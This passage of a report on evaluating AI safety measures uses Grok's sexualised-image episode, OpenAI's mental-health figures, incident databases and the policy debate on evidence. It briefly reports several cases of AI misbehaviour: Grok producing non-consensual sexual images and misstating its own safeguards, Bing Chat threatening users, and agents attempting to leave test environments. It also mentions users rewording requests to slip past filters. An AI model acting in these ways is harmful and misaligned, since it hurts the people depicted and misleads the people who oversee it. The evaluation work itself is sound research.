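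The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten, and the true chance is probably higher because several prompts came from the same conversations. Reuters said it could not tell whether the model, the policy or randomness was responsible. Both rounds took place after X had begun restricting Grok, so they can't show how much difference the restrictions made. They show that, two weeks after the announcement, a user who asked plainly could usually still get a picture somewhere in Grok.

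AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief does not explain how the researchers chose the conversations. If they looked where such material was likely to be, the finding shows that people were still making it but not how common it was. The next day, Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* described a Euronews test in which Grok refused a single request. Grok also claimed that nobody could reliably get such images any more, but a chatbot's account of its own safeguards is not evidence that they work.

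### The app and the website

Both restrictions applied to Grok on X, but xAI also offers Grok through a separate app and website. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make pictures in the app without subscribing. The website did not require a login, according to CIR's *Grok’d*, an analysis by a group of online investigators. One of the investigators used the website to alter a childhood photograph of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini.

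A user whom X turned away could therefore reach the same company's image generator in a minute or two. Displacement would be easier here than in almost any other case, and a count limited to X would not include any of it.

In February 2026 xAI's executives claimed that the company's Imagine tool had generated more than 6 billion images in 30 days, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*. That is about 200 million a day. Sexualised images on X averaged about 273,000 a day at the height of the craze, so if just one in 700 Imagine pictures was a sexualised image of a real person, the tool was producing as many as the public account had. Nobody outside xAI knows the proportion, and the 6 billion figure comes from a company presenting its growth.

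The move from X to the app might still have reduced harm. On X, 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a humiliating picture could appear under the woman's photograph. In the app, the user gets the picture in private and has to decide to share it. In the earlier formula for harm, R × p × s × v, the restriction may have lowered s, the probability of sharing, even if the number of pictures stayed the same. But AI Forensics found that pictures from the app and website could be far more explicit, including full nudity, so v, the average injury from each shared picture, may have risen.

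### Restrictions imposed at a peak

X restricted Grok because the numbers were extraordinary, which makes any later fall hard to interpret. Extraordinary numbers usually come down whatever anyone does.

Part of the reason is regression to the mean. Suppose that a website averages μ harmful images a week, with chance variation around that average, and that the correlation between one week and the next is r. In a simple model, after a week with y images, the expected number in the following week is

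μ + r(y − μ)

If weekly counts average 100 and the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.3, the expected count after a week of 160 is 118. A company that installs a filter after that week will see an average fall of 26% even if the filter does nothing.

Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor began a crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. In a 1968 paper, Donald Campbell and Laurence Ross plotted several years of deaths and compared Connecticut with neighbouring states. Deaths had often risen or fallen by similar amounts before, and the crackdown came right after an unusually bad year, so much of the fall could have happened without it.

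Grok's surge was a craze as well as a chance fluctuation. Musk's joke set it off, users copied each other, and many would presumably have got bored. If the number of images had returned to its level before 31 December, it would have fallen by 93%. It probably would not have fallen that far, because the easy editing feature had only launched on 29 December and some people would have kept using it. The counterfactual is the new normal level that the number would have reached, which nobody knows.

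### What an interrupted time series would need

Evaluators can deal with part of this problem by using many measurements instead of two. In an interrupted time series, they estimate the trend before the measure, extend it past the starting date, and compare it with what happened. Let Yₜ be the number of sexualised images on day t and T the day of the restriction, and let Dₜ be 0 before that day and 1 from then on. A common form is

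Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here a is the starting level, b the daily trend before the restriction, c the immediate jump, d the change in the trend and eₜ the variation that the model doesn't explain. The counterfactual is a + bt, the old trend continued. This design takes its counterfactual from the treated unit's own past, whereas synthetic control uses other units.

The period before a safety measure is a poor guide to what would have happened without it during a craze. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot posts 100,000 sexualised images on the first day, then 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 over the next three days, and the company restricts it on the fifth day.

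| Day | Images posted | Expected if growth had continued | Expected if the craze had peaked on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |

An evaluator who extends the straight line concludes that the restriction prevented 1.2 million images in three days, while one who thinks the craze had already ended on its own concludes that it prevented none. The counts from the four days before the restriction fit both views equally well.

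Only eleven days passed between the launch of Grok's editing feature and the limit to paying users, and they include New Year's Eve. That is too short a period to estimate a weekly pattern, let alone how a craze grows and fades. The days also aren't independent, since one day's popular pictures inspire the next day's requests. The second restriction came five days after the first, so it would be very hard to separate their effects even with perfect daily counts.

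A comparison series would help more than a longer series of the same counts. Ordinary picture edits on X, such as changed backgrounds, were subject to the same paywall but not the technical block. If both kinds of request fell on 9 January and only sexual requests fell again on the 14th, a general loss of interest in Grok would not easily explain the second fall. People tiring of the bikini joke in particular still could. Counts of sexual requests to another company's tool, if that tool did not change that week, could test that explanation, unless Grok's users had moved there.

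The counting method must also stay the same. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gave an average of about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day early in the week of 5 January. CIR counted 1,641 requests for edits in one hour on 7 January. The first figure is based on images that Grok posted, while the second comes from a keyword search that missed many requests. Combining them in one series would show a fall of three quarters before X had restricted anything. CIR acknowledged the limits of its search and warned against reading trends into its snapshot.

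Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the following months. NCOSE (2026), an American campaign group, cited an NBC News investigation in April that found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people posted publicly on X over the previous month. A later IBTimes UK article, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, described more. These findings can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 3 million, because reporters found the posts by searching and nobody knows how many they missed.

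On the available evidence, the restrictions very probably reduced what Grok posted publicly on X. The paywall blocked free users, Grok did not respond to requests it had previously granted, and Reuters found that the flood had stopped. The evidence does not show how much of the fall would have happened anyway, or what changed across all of xAI's services. The company could answer much of this from its logs. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its data on Grok until the end of 2026, so daily counts may still exist.

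### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

Developers can measure a change in their own model much more precisely than outsiders can measure a craze on X. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* how ChatGPT's answers had changed after an update it developed with mental health experts. It counted the responses that fell short of its own written standards.

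| Subject | Fall in poor responses, real conversations | Responses meeting the standard in difficult tests, old and new GPT-5 | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

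The difficult tests come close to a real counterfactual for the models' responses. OpenAI could give the old and new models the same prompts, so a fad or a change in users can't explain the difference. The comparison of real conversations is weaker because people may have written different things in different weeks, but unlike audits with simulated users, it includes people who were actually in distress.

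OpenAI reported the percentage reduction in poor answers in real conversations, but not the rates before and after the update. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If one in ten of them received a poor answer before the update, a 65% reduction would mean 78,000 fewer people receiving one each week, compared with 7,800 fewer if the initial rate was one in a hundred.

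OpenAI also wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and graded the result, so part of the gain may reflect answers that suit the grader. The outside clinicians found smaller improvements, though they compared the new model with a different older model. They agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good answer is.

The biggest omission from OpenAI's figures is what happened to the people afterward. A better answer might persuade someone to call a friend, or they might close the window and try a less cautious chatbot.

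### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of harm from AI systems. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs one called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and summarise news articles. The OECD warns on the site that these summaries don't represent its official views.

The Grok episode shows how news reports lead to such entries. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) followed the news of the 3 million estimate on 23 January, and its *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) followed the Reuters retest on 3 February. The first entry's AI-generated summary calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate had not established.

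The entry for the worst weeks covers millions of images, while the entry for the period after the restrictions covers a few dozen that reporters made of themselves. An evaluator who counted entries would find one for each period and might conclude that nothing had improved. The later entry exists only because reporters wanted to test a restriction X had announced, so a safety measure can increase the number of recorded incidents by drawing attention.

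Incident databases are much more useful for establishing that a kind of harm has occurred than for measuring how often it occurs. One well-documented case is enough to refute a developer's claim that nobody can use its model in a certain way. Evaluators can also use the entries to find rival explanations and the dates of other events, which they need for process tracing. A lack of entries is much weaker evidence that a harm has not occurred, particularly if victims keep it secret or newspapers no longer consider it newsworthy.

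### Hotline counts

The CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs in the United States, receives reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and from technology companies. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, about 14 times as many. Some of that rise surely reflects more abuse, but a count of reports combines several quantities:

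reports = N × h × d × l

The expected number of incident reports that mention AI is N × h × d × l, where N is the number of times people use generative AI, h is the share of those uses that are abusive, d is the probability that someone detects and reports an abusive use, and l is the probability that the report mentions AI. If use doubled, companies became twice as likely to detect and report abuse, and the people filing reports became 3.6 times as likely to mention AI, these reports would rise about 14-fold. The number of abusive uses (N × h) would only double, and the share of uses that were abusive would stay the same.

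American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. A company that installs a better filter will probably find more, and so file more reports, even as the filter blocks the images. The number of reports also depends on how companies file them. Total CyberTipline reports, on all subjects, fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began to combine reports about the same incident.

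The following year's figures were even harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the centre had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had been scanning data it collected to train its models. Finding old abuse images in training data is important, but the total doesn't measure how many new images people made with AI.

Victims' reports have a different bias, because a woman can report only a picture she knows about. She was likely to see one that Grok posted under her own photograph, but not one that a user made in the app and shared privately. Calls to helplines could therefore fall after the restriction on X even if harm did not.

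To separate these changes, evaluators need measurements that don't depend on people filing reports. They could survey pupils repeatedly, as suggested for trials in schools, though pupils too would know only about pictures they had seen or heard of. A hotline could also regularly recheck a fixed sample of its reports using the same criteria, to see whether staff had started to label AI material differently.

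### Reports of banned accounts

Developers sometimes publish reports of misuse they discovered and stopped. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The company banned the accounts and built a classifier to recognise similar activity. In October OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

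Such a report can be strong evidence that a mechanism operated in one case. Anthropic's staff noticed the activity, identified the accounts and closed them, so those steps worked. The report also shows that the safeguards had failed earlier, since the criminal had reached 17 organisations before then. After closing an account, as after a refusal, a developer usually can't see whether the person stopped or went elsewhere.

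The reports don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases the developer missed. Forty networks could be 80% of a total of 50, or 4% of 1,000. A rise in bans from one year to the next could come from more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

A developer could estimate how many malicious networks it has missed with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search independently, and one finds 40 networks and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all networks, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together missed about 42. The estimate is too low if some networks are hard for both teams to find, as the most skilled ones probably are.

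## When each approach is feasible and how they combine

X published no daily counts when it restricted Grok, so evaluators had to rely on scattered figures from outsiders. Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by checking which kind of evaluation a measure allows before it launches. Sometimes the company can also change the launch to allow a better evaluation.

### The conditions for each approach

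The UK Government lists conditions that make counterfactual evaluation more feasible. The measure should be discrete, so evaluators can separate it from other measures, and it should stay the same while they study it. Its effect should appear quickly and be large compared with everything else that is changing. Evaluators need data from before and after the launch on who got the measure and when. They also need a comparison group, which they can get from a phased start, random allocation, a cut-off score or a natural division between similar groups.

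The image website's filter meets most of these conditions. It is a single piece of software, it acts within days, and the company knows which accounts have it. Stability is the hardest condition to meet, because engineers may retrain the filter every few weeks. A six-month study would then give the average effect of several versions, most of them no longer in use. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for ministries that use AI in public services, recommends that evaluators run repeated short evaluations of systems that keep changing and specify which model they studied.

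HM Treasury's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* points out that careful targeting can eliminate the comparison group. If the company puts the filter on exactly the accounts most likely to make fake nudes, no similar accounts remain without it. If an accident delayed the filter in one region, evaluators could compare accounts there with similar accounts elsewhere that had it.

Theory-based evaluation suits cases where several measures start together, the measure or its surroundings keep changing, nobody can predict the outcomes, or no suitable counterfactual exists. The UK Government also recommends it for finding out whether a result would recur elsewhere. Most AI safety measures fit at least one of these descriptions. Even without a comparison group, evaluators still need records that can distinguish between rival explanations, and both approaches may be impossible if a company keeps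 no logs.

### Five measures

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of safety measure.

| Measure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A content filter on one platform | Counterfactual evaluation, preferably a randomised trial | The company can choose at random who gets the filter, and it has many users |
| A staged release | Counterfactual evaluation of early access, theory-based evaluation of the delay | The developer can choose early users by lottery, but the delay affects everyone |
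| An open-weight release | Theory-based evaluation, with experiments before publication | Everyone gets the model at once and nobody can withdraw it |
| A national law | Counterfactual evaluation if exposure varies and records began before the law, otherwise theory-based | The law starts everywhere on one day but affects some places or companies more than others |
| A safeguard against a catastrophe that has never occurred | Theory-based evaluation, with experiments on single links | There are no catastrophes to count, with or without the safeguard |

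The conclusion about the filter applies only to harms that are common enough to measure in a trial. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, a trial might need tens of millions of people, so evaluators would have to test each link in the causal chain instead.

In a staged release, developers usually give early access to people they trust. Those people differ from everyone else, so a low rate of misuse among them is weak evidence about the public. If more people apply than a developer can accept, the developer could choose applicants at random and compare those who got the model with those still waiting. That would show the effect of access, but not whether the delay gave the rest of society time to prepare, which was OpenAI's main reason for staging GPT-2.

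For open-weight models, the best time to run an experiment is before the weights are released, as in *Deep Ignorance*. After release, evaluators can still trace variants and downloads.

Whether a law can be evaluated against a counterfactual depends on the available records. The study of Germany's NetzDG worked because some towns had more readers of hateful posts than others and because two charities had been recording attacks since before the law. Many laws also apply only to companies above a certain size (two million users for NetzDG), so evaluators could compare companies just above the limit with those just below it. However, there may be few companies close to the limit, and some may stay below it on purpose.

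### No catastrophe in four years

Suppose that a developer's safeguard is meant to prevent an AI-assisted catastrophe, and that none has occurred in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's launch. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of none in T years is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for λ:

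λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If no catastrophe occurs in T years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After four years without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.75 a year. At that rate we would expect three catastrophes in four years, but we would still see none about 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to one catastrophe per century, we would need 300 years without one.

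Four years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against extreme claims. If catastrophes occurred at an average rate of two a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 1 in 3,000. But the record hardly helps distinguish a good safeguard from a useless one. Suppose the rate without a safeguard is 0.1 a year. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then 67% if the safeguard does nothing and 82% if it halves the rate. An evaluator who began with even odds between these two possibilities would end up 55% confident that the safeguard halves the rate. If she were instead comparing a useless safeguard with a perfect one, again starting from even odds, she would end up only 60% confident that it was perfect.

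Assuming a constant rate is also generous. If only last year's models could have caused the catastrophe, T is 1 and the limit is three a year.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against relying on a good record, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes were compatible with a failure risk of up to 28% per launch (1 − 0.05^(1/9), the exact calculation for so few trials). Counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights lowers that limit only to about 12%.

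Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. This was better evidence of the danger than the number of successful flights, and the failure of such a seal destroyed the shuttle. Evaluators of a safeguard against catastrophe can look for similar near misses, such as an AI agent's partly successful attempt to leave its test environment. Near misses are frequent enough to count, but evaluators have to assume that the safeguard reduces catastrophes in the same proportion. A safeguard that stops only clumsy attempts could halve the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

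Evaluators can also test each layer of protection separately and combine the results. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 defeats all three for the same reason, perhaps because the same language model runs every layer, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000. Testing the layers separately would give the same results in both cases, so evaluators must also attack the whole system.

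### Creating a comparison before the launch

The simplest way to keep a counterfactual available is a holdout group, a small random share of users who do not get the measure. Suppose a harm affects one user in 1,000 and the measure prevents a fifth of cases. A trial with two equal groups needs about 350,000 people in each. If a platform with ten million users protects everyone else, a holdout of about 200,000 is enough, because the protected group is so large that it adds almost no chance error. About 40 people in the holdout would suffer a harm that the measure would have prevented. The company has to decide whether the knowledge justifies that harm or whether to compare two versions of the measure instead.

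A phased rollout withholds the measure only temporarily. The UK Government describes one variant, the stepped-wedge trial, in which groups receive the measure one after another in random order. Evaluators can then use difference-in-differences to compare regions that have the measure with regions still waiting for it.

Evaluators need to choose their comparisons carefully if a measure's effect grows over time. In an invented example, each region would have 100 fake images a month without a filter. The filter prevents 10 of them in a region's first month of use and 30 in its second.

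| Fake images | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, filter from month 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| South, filter from month 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In month 2, North falls by 10 and South doesn't change, so difference-in-differences gives the correct answer of −10. In month 3, South gets the filter and falls by 10, but North falls by 20 because its filter is getting better. An evaluator who uses North as the comparison would conclude that the filter added 10 images in South. She should compare South only with regions that still have no filter. Once the last region has one, she can no longer measure long-term effects this way.

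Some measures are optional, such as alerts to the parents of teenage users. A company can offer the alerts to everyone and randomly choose which families get a reminder to switch them on. Suppose that 40% of the reminded families do so, compared with 10% of the others, and that a harm affects 9.4 in 1,000 teenagers in the first group and 10 in 1,000 in the second. The reminders reduced harm by 0.6 per 1,000 by persuading an extra 30% of families to use the alerts. Among those families, the alerts prevented 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 cases per 1,000 teenagers. This estimate is valid only if the reminder reduces harm solely through the alerts. If it also prompts parents to talk to their children, the estimate includes the effect of those conversations.

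Companies can also learn from decisions their software already makes, provided they log them. Suppose a filter blocks every request with a score above 0.80. People whose requests score 0.79 are probably much like people whose requests score 0.81, but only the second group gets a refusal. Evaluators can estimate the effect of a refusal on people near the threshold by comparing what the two groups do afterwards. This is called a regression discontinuity design. Persistent users bias the comparison by rewording their requests until they pass, which fills the group just below the threshold with determined people. Evaluators should therefore classify users by their first request. The company has to keep the score, the threshold and the filter version for every decision, because evaluators can't tell from the outcome alone which requests were near the threshold.

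Evaluators should preregister their studies, which means publishing the outcome they will measure, the comparison and the method of analysis before they see the results. The UK Government calls the broader principle "planning transparency". If a company tests twenty independent outcomes that its measure does not affect, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. A published plan lets readers check whether the reported outcome was the main one from the start or was chosen because its result looked good. Theory-based evaluators can preregister too, by writing down in advance which findings would count against their theory.

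### Data for outsiders

A company can do all of this and publish only the results it likes, so outside researchers need the data to check. Since 29 October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for unpublished data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They apply through a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

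The research must aim to understand risks to society in the EU or to assess platforms' measures against them, so the law covers evaluations of safety measures. Researchers could, for instance, ask for X's daily counts of sexual and ordinary picture edits by Grok around 9 and 14 January 2026. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

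A separate provision covers researchers' bulk access to data that anyone can see on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

The law gives researchers access to platforms' records, but it doesn't let them require a platform to run a holdout group for comparison or request data the platform never kept. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service the chatbot belongs to. Nobody holds logs for an open-weight model that people run at home.

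### Using the two approaches together

Theory should come first because it determines what an experiment has to measure. For instance, if pupils may switch to software they run at home, a trial in schools has to include pictures made with any tool. The heart-drug trial exposed the danger of flecainide only because the investigators counted deaths as well as extra heartbeats.

Evidence about the links can also show that a disappointing result comes from poor coverage rather than a weak filter. Suppose the filter halves harm wherever it operates but reaches only 30% of requests. The overall reduction is 15%, and a trial designed to detect a 30% reduction will probably not produce a significant result.

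A mechanism can also tell evaluators whether a finding will hold elsewhere. Imagine a trial on a platform where 80% of the people who request fake nudes are curious teenagers and 20% are determined adults. The filter prevents 70% of the harm from the first group and 10% of the harm from the second. If people in both groups would otherwise cause the same harm on average, the overall reduction is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

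On a second platform, where the shares are 30% and 70%, the same filter would prevent 28%. A company that knew only the average from the first trial would expect twice that benefit. The adjustment assumes that whether teenagers give up depends on how determined they are. If teenagers in the first trial gave up because they feared their school would find out, even teenagers on the second platform might persist.

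Experiments can measure a single uncertain link in a causal chain, such as how many blocked users try another service. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have their browsing recorded, give half of them a chatbot that refuses certain harmless requests, and count how many in each group get the answer elsewhere. People seeking fake nudes may be more persistent, so this would not give the number for them, but it would still be better than the guess evaluators have to use now.

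### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that researchers in the health sciences normally need evidence for two claims to establish causation: that the cause changes how often the effect occurs, and that a mechanism connects them.

Each kind of evidence compensates for a weakness in the other. Two things can vary together because of a hidden common cause, and evidence of a mechanism makes that explanation less likely. But another mechanism can cancel or outweigh a real one, as happened with the heart patients, and only a comparison shows the net effect.

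Ignaz Semmelweis's work shows both the appeal and the drawback of the thesis. In 1847 he made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many colleagues rejected his explanation, partly because it did not fit any mechanism they accepted. By the thesis's standard, he had not yet established the cause. Yet a hospital that waited for the germ theory of disease would have let many more women die, so deciding to act can require a different amount of evidence than establishing a cause.

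Critics such as Jeremy Howick and Alex Broadbent deny that evidence of a mechanism is necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked, and most people would agree that doctors already knew it relieved pain. Howick also stresses how often plausible mechanisms have misled doctors.

Defenders reply that researchers need to show only that some mechanism exists, not how it works. Phyllis Illari, another philosopher, adds that the two requirements concern what the evidence is about, not which type of study it comes from. A large randomised trial can therefore provide both kinds of evidence, since a lasting difference between randomly assigned groups is hard to explain unless something connects the treatment to the outcome. This answers the aspirin example, but it also makes the thesis much less demanding, because requiring both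 kinds of evidence then adds little to requiring a good trial.

For AI safety measures, the thesis is most useful when the comparison is weak. The study of the websites that grew after MrDeepfakes closed found a gap that better image generators could also explain. If researchers found the closed site's usernames on Website A, or its watermark on newly posted videos, they would have evidence of the mechanism, which the comparison doesn't provide. Researchers who run a randomised trial of a filter need such evidence much less to establish that the filter worked, and more to predict whether it would work for another company.

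### How much evidence a law should need

Legislators usually have to vote before either kind of evidence exists. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty harm. He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. The same year Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

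Casper and colleagues answered that essay in February 2025. They argue that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and there is no data on harms without precedent. Much of the research money also comes from the companies that regulation would affect. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar calls for more evidence to delay action for decades.

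Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 objectives, including registration of the most advanced models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine and partly met five, while Britain had met only one, by setting up its AI Security Institute.

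A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak evidence can favour a reporting rule. Suppose that a restriction costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40 if a suspected danger is real, which has a probability of 20%. Restricting now is worth 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2, so the government should not do it on present evidence. A reporting rule costs 0.5 and has an even chance of revealing a real danger in time to restrict. It is worth

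0.2 × 0.5 × (40 − 10) − 0.5 = 2.5

The reporting rule is better than both restricting now and doing nothing. If its reports always came too late, it would be worth −0.5. If the danger were 50% likely, restricting now would be worth 10, and waiting for reports would be slightly worse even if no harm occurred in the meantime.

Casper and colleagues consider the complaint that 15 requirements would burden developers, and reply that large companies have already promised to take many of these steps. This reply is weaker for small developers, who have made no such promises. The paper also addresses the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. It argues that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

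Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors set out a fuller position in July 2025, much of which their critics share. Like their critics, they warn that tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices to the public, monitor harm after release, and protect researchers who test models in good faith from bans and lawsuits. Researchers need this protection because many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to test them.

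Bommasani's group differs from Casper and colleagues mainly in how it would choose restrictions. It concentrates on marginal risk and on interventions that already have good evidence. If AI might help someone make a biological weapon, the group would look at the companies that sell the necessary biological materials as well as at the model, since better checks there would reduce the risk with or without AI. It also proposes agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Casper and colleagues put more weight on who is asking for evidence. They object that the 2024 essay did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The 2025 article lists such ties.

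The right standard of proof probably depends on how much can be learned by waiting. Fake intimate images are common, so a government that delays a restriction for a year to run a phased trial could learn a great deal, though some people would suffer harm in the meantime. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a fifth year without one lowers the rule of three's upper limit on its rate only from 0.75 to 0.6 a year. Proof from outcomes could come only after the catastrophe happened, so a legislator has to decide using evidence about the links between the measure and the harm, and how bad the outcome would be.

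Both sides' proposals would mostly produce documents, test results and incident reports, which theory-based evaluators could use straight away. But neither set of proposals includes a comparison group, and without one evaluators could seldom tell how much harm a rule prevented. A parliament could create one when it writes the law, for example by requiring a randomly chosen half of the platforms to comply six months before the rest.
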